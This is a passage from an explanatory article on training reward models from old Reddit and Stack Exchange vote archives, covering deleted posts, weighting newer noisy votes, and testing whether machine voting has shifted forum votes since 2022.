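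None of this removed the old copies, which anyone can still download in 2026. The obstacle for a company is legal risk, since Reddit sells licences for the same content. A licence may not replace the old copies, because Reddit's data interface, which Google and OpenAI pay to use, supplies current scores. Unless Reddit keeps dated votes and has agreed to share them, a paying customer can't find out what a comment's score was in 2022.

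Old copies also preserve posts that their authors have since deleted. If someone wrote about a divorce in 2016 and removed the post in 2020, an archive from 2016 may still contain it. Heitmann's *Arctic Shift* offers a form for removal requests and links to other archives' forms, but a request doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

For Stack Exchange, a developer can handle most deletions by comparing two dumps. They keep only the posts that are still in the newest dump, but take the text and votes from the 2022 one. This respects authors who deleted their answers and excludes bad answers that moderators have removed since 2022.

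### Can old data be used to check new data?

A developer can use both the old archive and new votes, for example by training a reward model on the archive and dropping newer pairs where its scores strongly contradict the votes. The closest test of this approach is a filter that Wang and colleagues tried and then abandoned because it trains the new model to repeat the old one's rankings.

Their objection is even stronger when the old model's knowledge stops in 2022. Suppose voters used to prefer one command, and a 2024 update removed it. New voters prefer the replacement, but the old model still ranks the removed command higher, so the filter discards their votes. The filter would do the most harm in cases like this, because newer data is useful mainly for recording such changes.

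Another option is to keep the newer pairs but give them less weight:

$$L = L_{\text{old}} + w\,L_{\text{new}}$$

Here each $L$ is the sum of the losses on one group of pairs. If a share *n* of the new labels is wrong at random, a new pair of closely matched answers carries about $(1 - 2n)^2$ times as much information as a clean one, which suggests using that factor as *w*. With 20% errors, *w* is 0.36. This works only for random errors. If machine voters share a bias, a lower weight reduces its effect but doesn't remove it.

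On Stack Overflow the weights hardly matter, because even 7,200 new pairs a year are very few compared with 14 million old ones. Recent data needs its own training stage after the forum pairs to have any influence. Askell and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used purpose-made comparisons this way. Neither team limited the forum stage to old votes, but the cutoff removes so little data that the results should be similar. The recent comparisons would then supply what the archive lacks, provided that people really made them.

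The old archive may be more useful for finding out whether voters have changed. A developer can compare votes from before and after the cutoff on pairs of answers that people wrote before it and nobody has edited since. The texts are the same, so if later voters favour longer or more chatbot-like answers more than earlier voters did, either machines are voting or people's taste has shifted.

Some change is normal, because software changes and voters can see the existing scores. The developer would therefore run the same comparison around an earlier date, such as 30 November 2018, to see how much votes shifted before ChatGPT. A much larger shift after 2022 would be a reason to distrust the newer votes, although it could reflect a change in human taste rather than machine votes. To tell the two apart, the developer would have to show some of the same pairs to people under supervision and see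 which set of votes they agreed with.
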